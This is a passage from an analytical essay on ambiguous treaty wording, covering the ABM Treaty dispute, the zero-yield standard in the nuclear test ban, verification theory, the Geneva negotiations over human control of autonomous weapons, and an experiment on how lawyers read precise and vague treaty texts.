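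Sofaer replied that the Senate consents to "the treaty that was made, irrespective of the explanations" it receives. Joe Biden, who chaired the hearing, called this "absolutely staggering". Sofaer had a point about international law, since what an American official tells senators does not by itself change what the Soviet Union agreed to. But his argument was a weak defence of the broad reading, because the Soviet government also said it had agreed to the narrow one.

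The administration never gave up its legal claim, but it said SDI would stay within the narrow reading as a matter of policy. Congress then turned the policy into a restriction on spending. Koplow explains that Congress did not state in the defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989 which reading was correct. The act allowed money only for tests on a list the administration had already published, and everyone agreed that those tests complied with the narrow reading. The White House and Congress thus settled which tests the Pentagon could run but left the treaty's meaning unresolved. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading, which applied until the United States left the treaty in 2002.

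### Ambiguities that negotiators planned and ones they missed

The evidence suggests that the ambiguity in the ABM Treaty was mostly discovered later. If the two delegations had planned it, each government would probably have kept its own reading in reserve from 1972. But the American negotiators thought they had banned space-based lasers, and their government told the Senate so. The Soviet Union, which had the most to gain from contradicting the Americans, agreed with this narrow reading in 1985.

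The best contrary evidence comes from the talks, where supporters of the broad reading say the Soviet delegation repeatedly refused to ban future kinds of defence. Sofaer also pointed out that Moscow made few statements about the treaty's scope before SDI. Soviet negotiators may have wanted to keep their options open, but this evidence doesn't show that both sides knowingly signed an unresolved text. The clause was complicated, and the US government looked for a gap in it to protect its new programme.

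*Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties* (Graham and Ifft, 1991), written by two American arms control officials, describes a clearer case of planned ambiguity in SALT II. Soviet missiles sent data, called telemetry, by radio during test flights, and the United States wanted to ban its encryption. The Soviet Union refused. The two sides agreed to ban encryption only where it "impedes verification" of compliance with the treaty, but they did not agree on when that was. The Soviet Union then encrypted more of its data, the United States alleged a violation, and Moscow answered that the practice did not impede verification.

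Graham and Ifft are not sure that the negotiators made a mistake. The alternative was no clause at all, which would in effect have legalised encryption. The weak clause at least gave the United States grounds to complain, and negotiators later worked out a clear ban for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START).

By contrast, they attribute a problem in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to carelessness. The treaty bans explosions that spread radioactive "debris" beyond the testing state's borders. American officials took the English word to include gas, while the Russian word refers to particles. The mismatch had not helped negotiators agree on the treaty, and it caused years of accusations.

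An undefined term also gives a country less protection when the facts contradict its explanation. The ABM Treaty required each side to build new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a nationwide defence. It exempted radars for tracking objects in space but gave no test for distinguishing them from early-warning radars. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, and said that it was for tracking satellites. Few experts believed this, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

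Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, think the Krasnoyarsk radar had little military importance. They note that the American accusation that the radar violated the ABM Treaty became public shortly after Reagan announced SDI, and that the accusation helped his administration answer critics who said SDI was incompatible with the same treaty.

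### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion or specify a minimum yield (the energy an explosion releases).

At first, the nuclear powers did not want to ban everything. Their weapons laboratories hoped to keep some very small tests, mainly to check that old warheads were still safe and reliable. Accounts of the talks in 1994 and 1995 give roughly these proposals for the largest permitted yield, measured as the equivalent weight of TNT:

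| Government | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| United States | 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) |
| Britain | 100 pounds (45 kilograms) |
| Russia | 10 tons |
| France | 200 tons or more |

Parts of the US Defense Department wanted a limit of 500 tons. Each government preferred a limit that would allow the tests it found useful, and many states without nuclear weapons objected to any limit above zero. A ban that allowed 200-ton explosions would have been hard to describe as comprehensive. It would also have been hard to police, because a seismometer cannot reliably distinguish 200 tons from 300.

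In August 1995 France and then the United States endorsed a ban on nuclear tests of any yield. An American panel of scientists had advised that tests with yields below about 500 tons would add little to confidence in existing weapons. Britain and Russia accepted this "zero-yield" standard over the following months. In June 1996 China dropped its demand for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions.

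The negotiators did not write "zero yield" into the test ban treaty. The American government later told the Senate that it had considered a technical definition unnecessary and probably harmful, since governments might assume that anything missing from a list of forbidden experiments was allowed. It said that the parties shared an understanding of the ban. Relying on a shared understanding is risky because, if a government later denies that it shared it, the others have to prove otherwise from speeches and negotiating records.

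"Zero" also can't mean that no nuclear energy is released, because even a piece of plutonium on a table releases a little as its atoms decay. In December 2022, an American laboratory used lasers to fuse hydrogen in a capsule and produced about 3 megajoules, roughly the energy of 750 grams of TNT. The United States maintains that the treaty permits such fusion experiments.

For weapons experiments, the United States draws the line at a self-sustaining chain reaction. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes an average of 0.9 more, the reaction is subcritical, and one initial split leads to about ten in total before the reaction dies out. If each split causes more than one other on average, the reaction is supercritical and grows until the material blows itself apart.

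If the number of atoms splitting doubles at each step, a chain reaction that starts with one atom takes about 58 doublings to release as much energy as 4 pounds of TNT and about 77 to release as much as 1,000 tons. This all happens in around a millionth of a second. There is therefore a clear physical line between reactions that die out and reactions that grow, but not between small growing reactions and large ones, which is a good reason to put the limit at criticality.

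The United States, Russia and China are thought to conduct subcritical tests, in which conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The dispute is about slightly larger experiments that start one but may release less nuclear energy than the conventional explosives around them. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), says that China and Russia may think the treaty permits chain reactions if the explosion is small enough.

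Vague limits on testing need not cause disputes. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Designers could not predict yields exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. Graham and Ifft report that this wording never caused a problem. Both sides knew roughly where the limit was, and exceeding it by a few kilotons gave neither much of an advantage. Under a zero-yield ban, however, even a very small test is a violation.

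### Accusations against Russia and China

American officials have for years suspected Russia of conducting small supercritical tests. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing the zero-yield standard, and the State Department later made similar charges in its reports. Russia has denied breaking its moratorium on testing.

The United States made its charge against China much more specific on 6 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a "yield-producing" test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. China's foreign ministry called the claims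 "outright lies" and accused Washington of looking for an excuse to test.

The organisation preparing to enforce the test ban did not support the American charge. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) quotes its head, Robert Floyd, as saying its monitoring network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. He also said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, so the lack of a detection does not rule out a smaller one. Lewis examined public seismic data and found no sign of an explosion near the Chinese test site.

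Later in February, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said that data from Kazakhstan showed an explosion of magnitude 2.75, and that an earthquake or mining blast was very unlikely, according to TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*. Even if it was an explosion, the magnitude doesn't show how large it was. By a common rule of thumb for hard rock, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of only about 5 tons, which conventional explosives could produce. If the device was in a cavity that weakened the signal 70 times, which is near the most that decoupling can achieve, the yield would be nearly 400 tons.

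The dispute over China is thus mainly about facts. A test of several hundred tons would violate a ban on nuclear explosions under any plausible reading. DiNanno similarly said that China hid its tests because it "recognized" that they violated its commitments. The secrecy is weaker evidence than he suggested, since governments also hide weapons experiments that they consider lawful. The meaning of "explosion" would matter more if the Chinese test had a yield of only a few kilograms, as some suspected Russian experiments may have had.

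The treaty's on-site inspections offer a way to investigate, but they will become available only when the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (September 2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reported that 179 states had ratified the treaty and that Moscow blamed Washington for the delay. For now, the main restraints on the three powers are their declared moratoriums and a signatory's general duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty.

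The American moratorium is now in doubt as well. In 2025, President Trump called for tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Yeaw said this did not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere, and that the standard was whatever Russia and China were doing. If the United States conducted small supercritical tests to match them, it would be adopting the looser practice it accuses them of, and zero yield would be much harder to defend as the parties' shared understanding.

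Yeaw gave no date for a test. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 1 October 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives that was meant to make decoupled nuclear tests easier to spot.

### When both the facts and the meaning are in doubt

Better detection should reduce doubt about what happened in 2020 or might happen next. Barry O'Neill, a Canadian game theorist, showed that it can sometimes have the opposite effect. In O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, one state decides whether to cheat and another watches for signs of it. Let *v* be the chance of cheating before any evidence arrives, *h* the chance of an alarm if the state cheats, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it does not. After an alarm, the chance that the state cheated is

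*vh* / [*vh* + (1 − *v*)*f*].

O'Neill compares two detection systems. The poorer one sounds an alarm 30 percent of the time when the other state cheats and 20 percent of the time when it complies. It deters so badly that the other state cheats 53 percent of the time, and after an alarm the chance that it cheated is 63 percent. The better system has alarm rates of 76 and 10 percent. With this system, the other state cheats only 12 percent of the time, but after an alarm the chance that it cheated is just 50 percent.

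Cheating is much rarer under the better system because the other state has less reason to cheat. A larger share of alarms are therefore false, which leaves the observer less certain after an alarm, but the observer's expected payoff still rises from 0.73 to 0.89, where 1 is the best possible result. O'Neill was arguing against the Reagan administration's demand for verification that left as little ambiguity as possible. He thought governments should judge a system by how well it deters cheating and avoids false accusations, not by how sure it makes them feel.

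His model deals only with doubt about facts, but doubt about meaning is easy to add. Suppose a seismic network has the rates of O'Neill's better system, and a rival conducts a small nuclear experiment with probability 0.12 when the treaty clearly bans it. Under open wording, the rival can tell itself that the experiment is legal, so the probability rises to 0.30. Suppose also that a neutral government would be only 50 percent likely to call the experiment a breach. The 0.30 and 50 percent figures are invented.

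| | Clear ban | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an experiment before an alarm | 12% | 30% |
| Chance of an experiment after an alarm | 50% | 77% |
| Chance that an experiment counts as a breach | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of a breach after an alarm | 50% | 38% |

Under the open wording, an alarm is stronger evidence that the experiment took place but weaker evidence that anyone broke the treaty. With perfect detectors, the chance of a breach after an alarm would rise to 100 percent under the clear ban but only 50 percent under the open one. Governments would also disagree more under the open wording, even if they trusted the same seismometers. A government sure of the strict reading would put the chance of a breach at 77 percent, while a government sure that small experiments are legal would put it at zero.

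The calculation treats the two doubts as independent, but they sometimes aren't. Proof that a state had tried hard to hide an experiment might make neutral governments slightly more willing to believe that it knew the experiment was forbidden. The size of the explosion also affects both doubts, because a larger explosion is easier to detect and harder to describe as something else.

Doubts about facts seem to have caused more of the Cold War disputes than unclear wording did. O'Neill examined twelve American accusations against the Soviet Union from 1987 and the replies by the Arms Control Association, an American group that favoured the treaties. By his count, six disputes were mainly about facts, two about wording, two about both and two about neither. However, his list comes late in the period, and Podvig and Woolf say that many of the earlier concerns arose from vague or ambiguous treaty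 language.

One of the two mixed cases involved the SS-25, a Soviet missile that the United States alleged had too high a throw-weight for SALT II. Negotiators had chosen to measure throw-weight partly to avoid another argument like the one over the SS-19. The two governments then disagreed about how much the new missile could carry and what to count when measuring the older missile they compared it with.

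## "Meaningful human control" in the talks on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments in Geneva have argued about how much control people must keep over weapons that choose their own targets. Such control is much harder to measure than a missile's throw-weight.

Once someone has switched on an autonomous weapon, it can select a target and attack without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose remote pilot picks the targets isn't autonomous in this sense. Autonomous weapons don't have to use artificial intelligence.

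The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, blinding lasers and some other weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus. Autonomous weapons already fall under international humanitarian law, the rules on how to fight wars. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need further rules, and much of the argument has been about how to word the human role.

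### Where the phrase came from

Writers usually credit the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In early 2013 the British government told Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots*, published that April, Article 36 replied that the promise meant little unless the government explained what it counted as control. The group asked for a commitment to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

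Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They started from the premises that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that somebody who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude such button-pressing. Article 36 had deliberately picked a broad word and left governments to work out its content.

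The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly once the CCW talks began in 2014. No government wanted to argue against meaningful control, and states that wanted a ban could use the phrase as easily as states that wanted only light regulation. It also let delegates discuss what people should do without first agreeing on which machines were autonomous, a question that had already taken up a lot of time.

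### What it leaves open

Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar. The phrase "meaningful human control" leaves undecided whether the crew's choices are enough.

"Control" could mean control over the weapon, most of which the crew gives up at launch, or control over the weapon's effects, which the crew may keep if only enemy radars are transmitting in the area. The phrase also leaves open who must exercise control and when. Engineers decide which signals the drone will recognise, perhaps years before a war. A commander picks the area hours before the attack, and the crew launches the drone minutes before.

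Deciding how much control is enough is harder still. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. Soldiers made the decision to fire, but they relied on that classification and, with about a minute to decide, had little time to check it.

In the terms used earlier, "control" is ambiguous, since it can refer to the weapon or to its effects. "Meaningful" is vague, so two governments could accept the same definition of control and still disagree about whether one minute of it was enough to be meaningful.

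### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has its own, slightly older phrase. A Defense Department directive of November 2012 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2023 revision kept these words.

A person can exercise judgment well before an attack and then have no further influence on it, whereas control suggests a continuing power to affect what happens. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, and that an operator who approves every strike a machine recommends may control the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Article 36 wanted to exclude almost the same kind of operator, one who merely presses a button.

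"Appropriate" and "meaningful" are both vague, but a government could more easily use "appropriate" to defend having little human judgment. It could claim that the appropriate level during a missile attack is close to none, but it would have more trouble calling that level meaningful.

### The case for the open phrase and the case against it

Humanitarian law already relies on open standards, which is a good reason not to dismiss "meaningful human control". The rule against disproportionate civilian harm has no numerical threshold, yet commanders and courts apply it. A single precise test would also fit some weapons badly. A torpedo in the open ocean endangers few civilians, so its crew may need less control than the crew of a drone over a city.

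The phrase also kept opponents in the same talks. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that its imprecision helped make it popular. She proposed existing humanitarian law as the minimum standard for interpreting it.

The main objection to the phrase is that governments can adopt it without changing anything. Britain was already promising human control in 2013, and a government that owns a Harpy can say that its crews control it. Military manuals and court decisions have given proportionality some content over several decades, but "meaningful" has no such history, which weakens the comparison between them. If governments begin by calling all their existing weapons meaningfully controlled, their practice will give the word very little content.

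Some military analysts worry that a standard for human control could be too strict. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), wanted the discussion to start from how people control weapons now. A standard stricter than current practice might prohibit weapons that nobody objects to, or favour an unguided bomb, which a pilot releases by hand, over a more accurate weapon that picks its own target.

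Humanitarian law would still apply to autonomous weapons if a future protocol left out "meaningful human control". The phrase therefore adds a duty only if it requires more than existing law does, and governments disagree about whether it does.

### The Geneva expert group's wording

From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on a text under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In 2023, member states had asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament called this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. "Instrument" can mean a binding treaty or a political declaration, so states that wanted only a treaty and states that wanted only a declaration could both agree to start work.

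By December 2025 the group had a provisional text on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The group wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. The word "meaningful" did not appear in the text. The new phrase combined "appropriate" and "judgement", from the American wording, with the campaigners' "control".

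The draft included specific measures beyond the formula. Under it, states "should" put the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. People would have to approve significant changes to a mission. They should also be able to switch a weapon off in time, or it should be able to disable itself. Separately, the draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires.

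The chair, Robert in den Bosch, changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" for the last week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Most readers would take "human" to describe both nouns in the first version, but it describes only "judgment" in the second. Another sentence in his proposal partly fixed this by stating that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly".

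The United Nations (2026) transcripts of the discussion come from speech-recognition software and are not official records, but the speakers' positions are clear enough.

| Speaker | Order of the words | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Supported the change | The old order suggested ongoing human control |
| United Kingdom | Supported the change | Human mechanisms are only one part of how armed forces exercise control |
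| Greece | Preferred the old order but could accept the new one | The text still made clear that humans exercise the control |
| Canada | Preferred the old order but could accept the new one | The text had to keep the human role in deciding how much control was necessary |
| Norway | Very sceptical but willing to consider it | The rest of the passage had to preserve the substance of human control |
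| Pakistan | Preferred the old order | "Control" alone might suggest that a machine could control itself |
| Red Cross | Took no clear position on the order | The law requires humans to control a weapon's effects, not necessarily the weapon |

Israel gained the most from the change. Its delegate said that joining the two nouns "strongly invites" the reading that people must control a weapon while it operates. He wanted human judgment to include the design of a system, its settings and the decision to activate it. He could accept the passage more easily with the nouns separated.

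Britain had a different reason. When Portugal insisted that control must be human, the British delegate replied that armed forces also use rules and technical limits. In Britain's view, humans had to keep the judgment, and the control measures would put that judgment into effect. A British official could therefore support the new order without thinking that it reduced the human role.

The statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, made the change easier to defend. The ICRC accepted that the law does not always require direct control over a weapon, but it maintained that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects, and it wanted strict measures to ensure this. Human Rights Watch (2026), by contrast, asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns.

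Reversing the words removed an implication that Israel and some others opposed, but the disagreement remained. Greece and Canada had to rely on the next sentence of the text for what they had lost. Norway had called even the old phrase "already a major concession", which helps explain why it was reluctant to concede more.

### When a human decision is enough

The next sentence of the chair's proposal caused a separate dispute. It allowed people to exercise control indirectly "provided they determine", from the attack's expected effects, that the attack will comply with humanitarian law.

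Norway thought this clause required too little, because a single decision before activation might satisfy it. Its delegate cited the duty of constant care to spare civilians, which can require an attacker to reconsider when circumstances change. Israel feared that the same clause would require a person to make a fresh determination for every use, and asked the chair to delete the words.

Pakistan's delegate argued that a commander could satisfy the clause by deciding in good faith that a weapon will operate lawfully, even if nobody can restrain it afterwards. He distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act.

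Ireland proposed that people should remain able to put their judgments into effect while the system operated. Norway and Pakistan supported the idea, and Norway's version specified that this did not mean constant direct control. Singapore still doubted that it was practical. Its delegate gave the example of an air-defence system with only seconds to respond to incoming threats, too little time for a person to intervene usefully.

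Suppose an air-defence battery protects a port. Its radar has a range of 12 kilometres, so a missile flying at 600 metres a second will arrive 20 seconds after it first appears. If the computer needs 4 seconds to track the missile and the interceptor must leave 10 seconds before impact, an officer has 6 seconds to decide whether to fire. That might be enough for one missile. If twelve arrive together, the officer has half a second for each, so the commander sets the battery to fire automatically.

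At two o'clock she checks the flight plans, draws a zone over the sea and activates the battery for eight hours. Because the enemy also uses slow drones, the battery will attack anything faster than 40 metres a second. She reasonably concludes that nothing civilian will enter the zone. At four o'clock a rescue helicopter has to cross it at 60 metres a second.

One reading of "control and human judgment" is that the commander did what was necessary at two o'clock, when she chose the zone, the speed and the hours and judged that the attack would be lawful. The other is that she or her crew must also be able to act on a new judgment when the facts change.

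| Situation | The earlier judgment is enough | People must be able to act on a new judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve missiles, 20 seconds away | Automatic fire is allowed | Automatic fire is allowed |
| The helicopter, and a battery the crew can pause | The phrase adds no duty to pause | The crew must be able to pause it, and can |
| The helicopter, and a battery nobody can pause | The phrase allows the battery | The phrase forbids using the battery this way |

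The two readings give the same result for the missiles, so Singapore's objection is weaker than it looks, at least against Norway's version, which would not require anyone to approve each shot. The missiles leave the crew no time to act, but the same battery also faces the helicopter, which needs 200 seconds to cover the 12 kilometres. The crew could use a working off switch in that time.

Suppose the battery has no off switch and shoots the helicopter down. Both governments accept the radar record. The battery's government says a human judged the attack on its anticipated effects and controlled it indirectly. The helicopter's government says nobody had any control by four o'clock.

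Other law would narrow the dispute. The 1977 protocol requires its parties to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Many states that never joined it, including the United States, accept some version of this duty. A crew that saw the helicopter and could have stopped the battery but did not would therefore face legal trouble on either reading. But it is less clear that the duty obliges an army to buy weapons whose attacks it can cancel. Ireland's proposal would have closed that gap.

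### Measures that were neither mandatory nor optional

The list of practical measures, which included timely deactivation in December, did not settle the matter because by September the delegations disagreed about whether the list was binding. Egypt and the ICRC said that states had to apply all the measures. Israel, the United States and South Korea saw them as tools that might help in some circumstances. Canada also denied that they were existing obligations or that a state had to meet all of them.

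In den Bosch wrote an opening line for the list that did not say whether the measures were mandatory or optional. Norway's delegate called this "quite clever". Pakistan wanted the measures to be mandatory but said that, if this was impossible, the text should at least not make them optional. Negotiators rarely describe constructive ambiguity so openly. Bangladesh, however, warned that soft wording could make essential safeguards optional.

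Open wording was riskier in the measures than in the phrase about control. A government can give a vague principle some content by adding specific measures, but if the measures are also vague, a critic has nothing more definite to cite.

The draft had also become less specific. The December version included the number of attacks a weapon could make alone, but the chair's September proposal left it out. Norway and Nigeria asked for it back. Some delegations thought, correctly, that "scale of operation" already covered it, but a cap of five attacks is easier to check than a limited scale. The ICRC wanted to restore a rule that autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge, by contrast, becomes a military target only because of how an army uses it, and it may have gone back to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

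### What the chair and Turkey put on record

Before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch read out his understanding of the paragraph describing which weapons the text covered. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the description depended on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but not adopted them. Under a capability test, a government can't exempt a weapon by claiming to have built it for another purpose, as Iran could try to do with its missiles under the Security Council's 2015 wording.

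Such a test also covers more weapons. The American Phalanx gun, which has defended warships since 1980, has an automatic mode. It would presumably count even on a ship whose captain never used that mode, unless governments agreed to exclude it. The December draft allowed them to exclude certain systems later. But states that already own such weapons have more reason to resist strict rules when the definition covers them.

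In den Bosch also clarified that a "specific group of targets" meant a group that the people planning the attack had picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A crew that sends a missile at five tanks it has identified has chosen the group, but if the crew tells the missile to find any tank in a valley, the missile selects targets within a category and remains covered. Without this explanation, a lawyer could have called "all tanks in the valley" a specific group and exempted much of what the talks were about.

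The chair asked whether anyone wanted to comment, and nobody objected. His explanation is useful evidence, but it isn't an agreed definition. If governments later turn the text into a protocol, his remarks will probably count only as drafting history.

Turkey then read an interpretive statement saying it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It took the word "must" in the text to describe duties each state already had. Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol, and it did not want anyone to cite its consent as proof that the protocol's rules bound it anyway. It added that "control and human judgment" set no new standard and did not require constant direct human control. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

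Most supporters of stronger rules would accept Turkey's point about constant control, since Norway had said the same. Turkey's claim that the words set no new standard matters more. On that reading, the clause adds nothing, because any government that breaks it must already have broken humanitarian law. Turkey asked for its statement to appear in the meeting's record, so other governments cannot easily say later that Turkey accepted a new duty.

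### The last hours of the expert group

The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. When in den Bosch presented it the following week, he said the report required control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict", according to another United Nations transcript.

Those last words resemble a compromise the United States had proposed during the week. Israel had wanted the text to mention only humanitarian law, because it feared that broader wording would bring in duties from other areas of law, but it was willing to consider the American phrase. Norway could accept the same phrase because it read it as including human rights law, to the extent that human rights law applies in war.

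Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. He did not name the delegations or list the paragraphs. The group had probably cut or merged at least two paragraphs that came before the list of measures, because the list was in paragraph 38 earlier in the week and Turkey's statement on the last day seems to place it in paragraph 36.

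A threat to block consensus is most effective at the end, when the other delegations have no time to test whether it is a bluff and stand to lose three years of work. Austria still joined the consensus and called the common understanding "no minor feat". It considered the elements now solid enough for negotiations on a protocol.

Russia drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. It welcomed the text but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It agreed that human control was important for obeying the law, but said states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves, which would leave each government to judge whether its own weapons were under control.

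### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members held their five-yearly review conference from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Campaigners also wanted a deadline, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. In October, 163 states had supported negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

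The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday and agreed on less. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will spend two years working out an instrument and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

The conference president told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegations agreed on "develop" instead, while WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, gives the word as "elaborate". The difference may only reflect translation, since Yeni Şafak relied on a Swiss broadcaster and the French *élaborer* can mean either.

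A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. Unlike that mandate, the CCW's does not state that the result will be a convention. States that want a treaty can therefore say that drafting has begun, while states that oppose one can say that they have agreed only to write a document.

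The conference president and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu said the path to a binding treaty was still open, though she acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. She urged governments to start at once and make the instrument as strong as possible. Their case rests on the change of task, since the new group is supposed to produce the instrument itself, while the old one could formulate only elements of an instrument.

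The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said governments had put off the decision for another two years. Activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States, which both opposed a binding agreement.

As critics say, the conference did not settle the hardest question. Delay also favours some states over others, as it did in the dispute over Israeli settlements. Governments already building autonomous weapons can continue until 2028, and each new weapon gives them another reason to prefer a loose definition of control. Activists say that armies have already, in a few cases, used drones that strike independently, though such weapons are not yet widespread.

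A binding text in November might not have prevented this. The CCW needed Russian and American consent to adopt a negotiating mandate, and a protocol binds only the states that ratify it. An instrument those two governments help write may affect more weapons than a stricter one they ignore.

The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments dissatisfied with its results on landmines and cluster munitions negotiated separate bans in 1997 and 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither. Even so, the possibility of a separate treaty gives the holdouts some reason not to block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028.

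## What has been measured about vague, general and precise rules

The delegates in Geneva who argued over "control" and "judgment" had to guess how lawyers would later read those words. Researchers have seldom tested such guesses. In the most direct test, Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave legally trained people different versions of an invented treaty and compared their readings.

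### An experiment with an invented satellite treaty

Canfil registered his plan in July 2020, before he collected any data, and ran the experiment as a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. He recruited participants through national security law societies at five American law schools. More than 1,000 people signed up, and 450 proved their status and took part. All had at least a year of graduate legal training, and 41 percent reported some experience practicing law. The median participant spent over two hours on the task and wrote about 600 words.

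The materials are set in 2039. An "Orbital Convention", which every country has ratified, limits each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites but sets no limit on "permitted" ones. One country has reached its limit and has invented a new satellite, XNS, which it may deploy only if XNS doesn't count as restricted. Each participant had to advise a client on how to classify XNS.

Canfil varied three features at random:

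| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Familiar: XNS returns to its starting point, though not on every pass | Novel: XNS never exactly repeats its path, which depends on the Earth, Moon and Sun together |
| Treaty text | Precise: for example, an orbit around a "planetary barycenter" (the centre of mass of a planetary system) | Imprecise: for example, an orbit around a "gravitational centerpoint" |
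| Client | A neutral registration office that wants an unbiased answer | The government that invented XNS and calls it a top national priority |

This produced eight combinations, with about 56 people in each. Participants said whether XNS was restricted or permitted and how confident they were. Canfil multiplied the two answers to get a seven-point score, which implies a scale from −3 (certainly permitted) to +3 (certainly restricted).

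With the familiar satellite, which the treaty's drafters could have foreseen, the precise text raised the score by 1.659 points compared with the imprecise text, meaning that lawyers were surer the treaty restricted it. With the novel satellite, which the drafters could not have foreseen, the precise text lowered the score by 3.178 points, about half the length of the scale, so lawyers were much more willing to permit it. The second figure is the sum of 1.659 and the interaction Canfil reports, −4.837, which is the amount by which the effect of precise wording changed when the technology was new.

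The client's interest made little difference to the scores. Advisers to the inventing government scored 0.272 points lower than advisers to the neutral office, a difference that was not statistically significant. But among advisers who recommended restraint, those for the neutral office relied more on the plain meaning of the text, while those for the government warned their client about its credibility.

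Canfil concludes that general words still apply when technology changes, while readers disagree about what vague words mean. A satellite on an unusual path still has a gravitational centerpoint, so a lawyer who wants to exempt it must argue against the ordinary meaning of that phrase. With a vague word such as "significant", both sides have equally good arguments.

### What the experiment leaves untested

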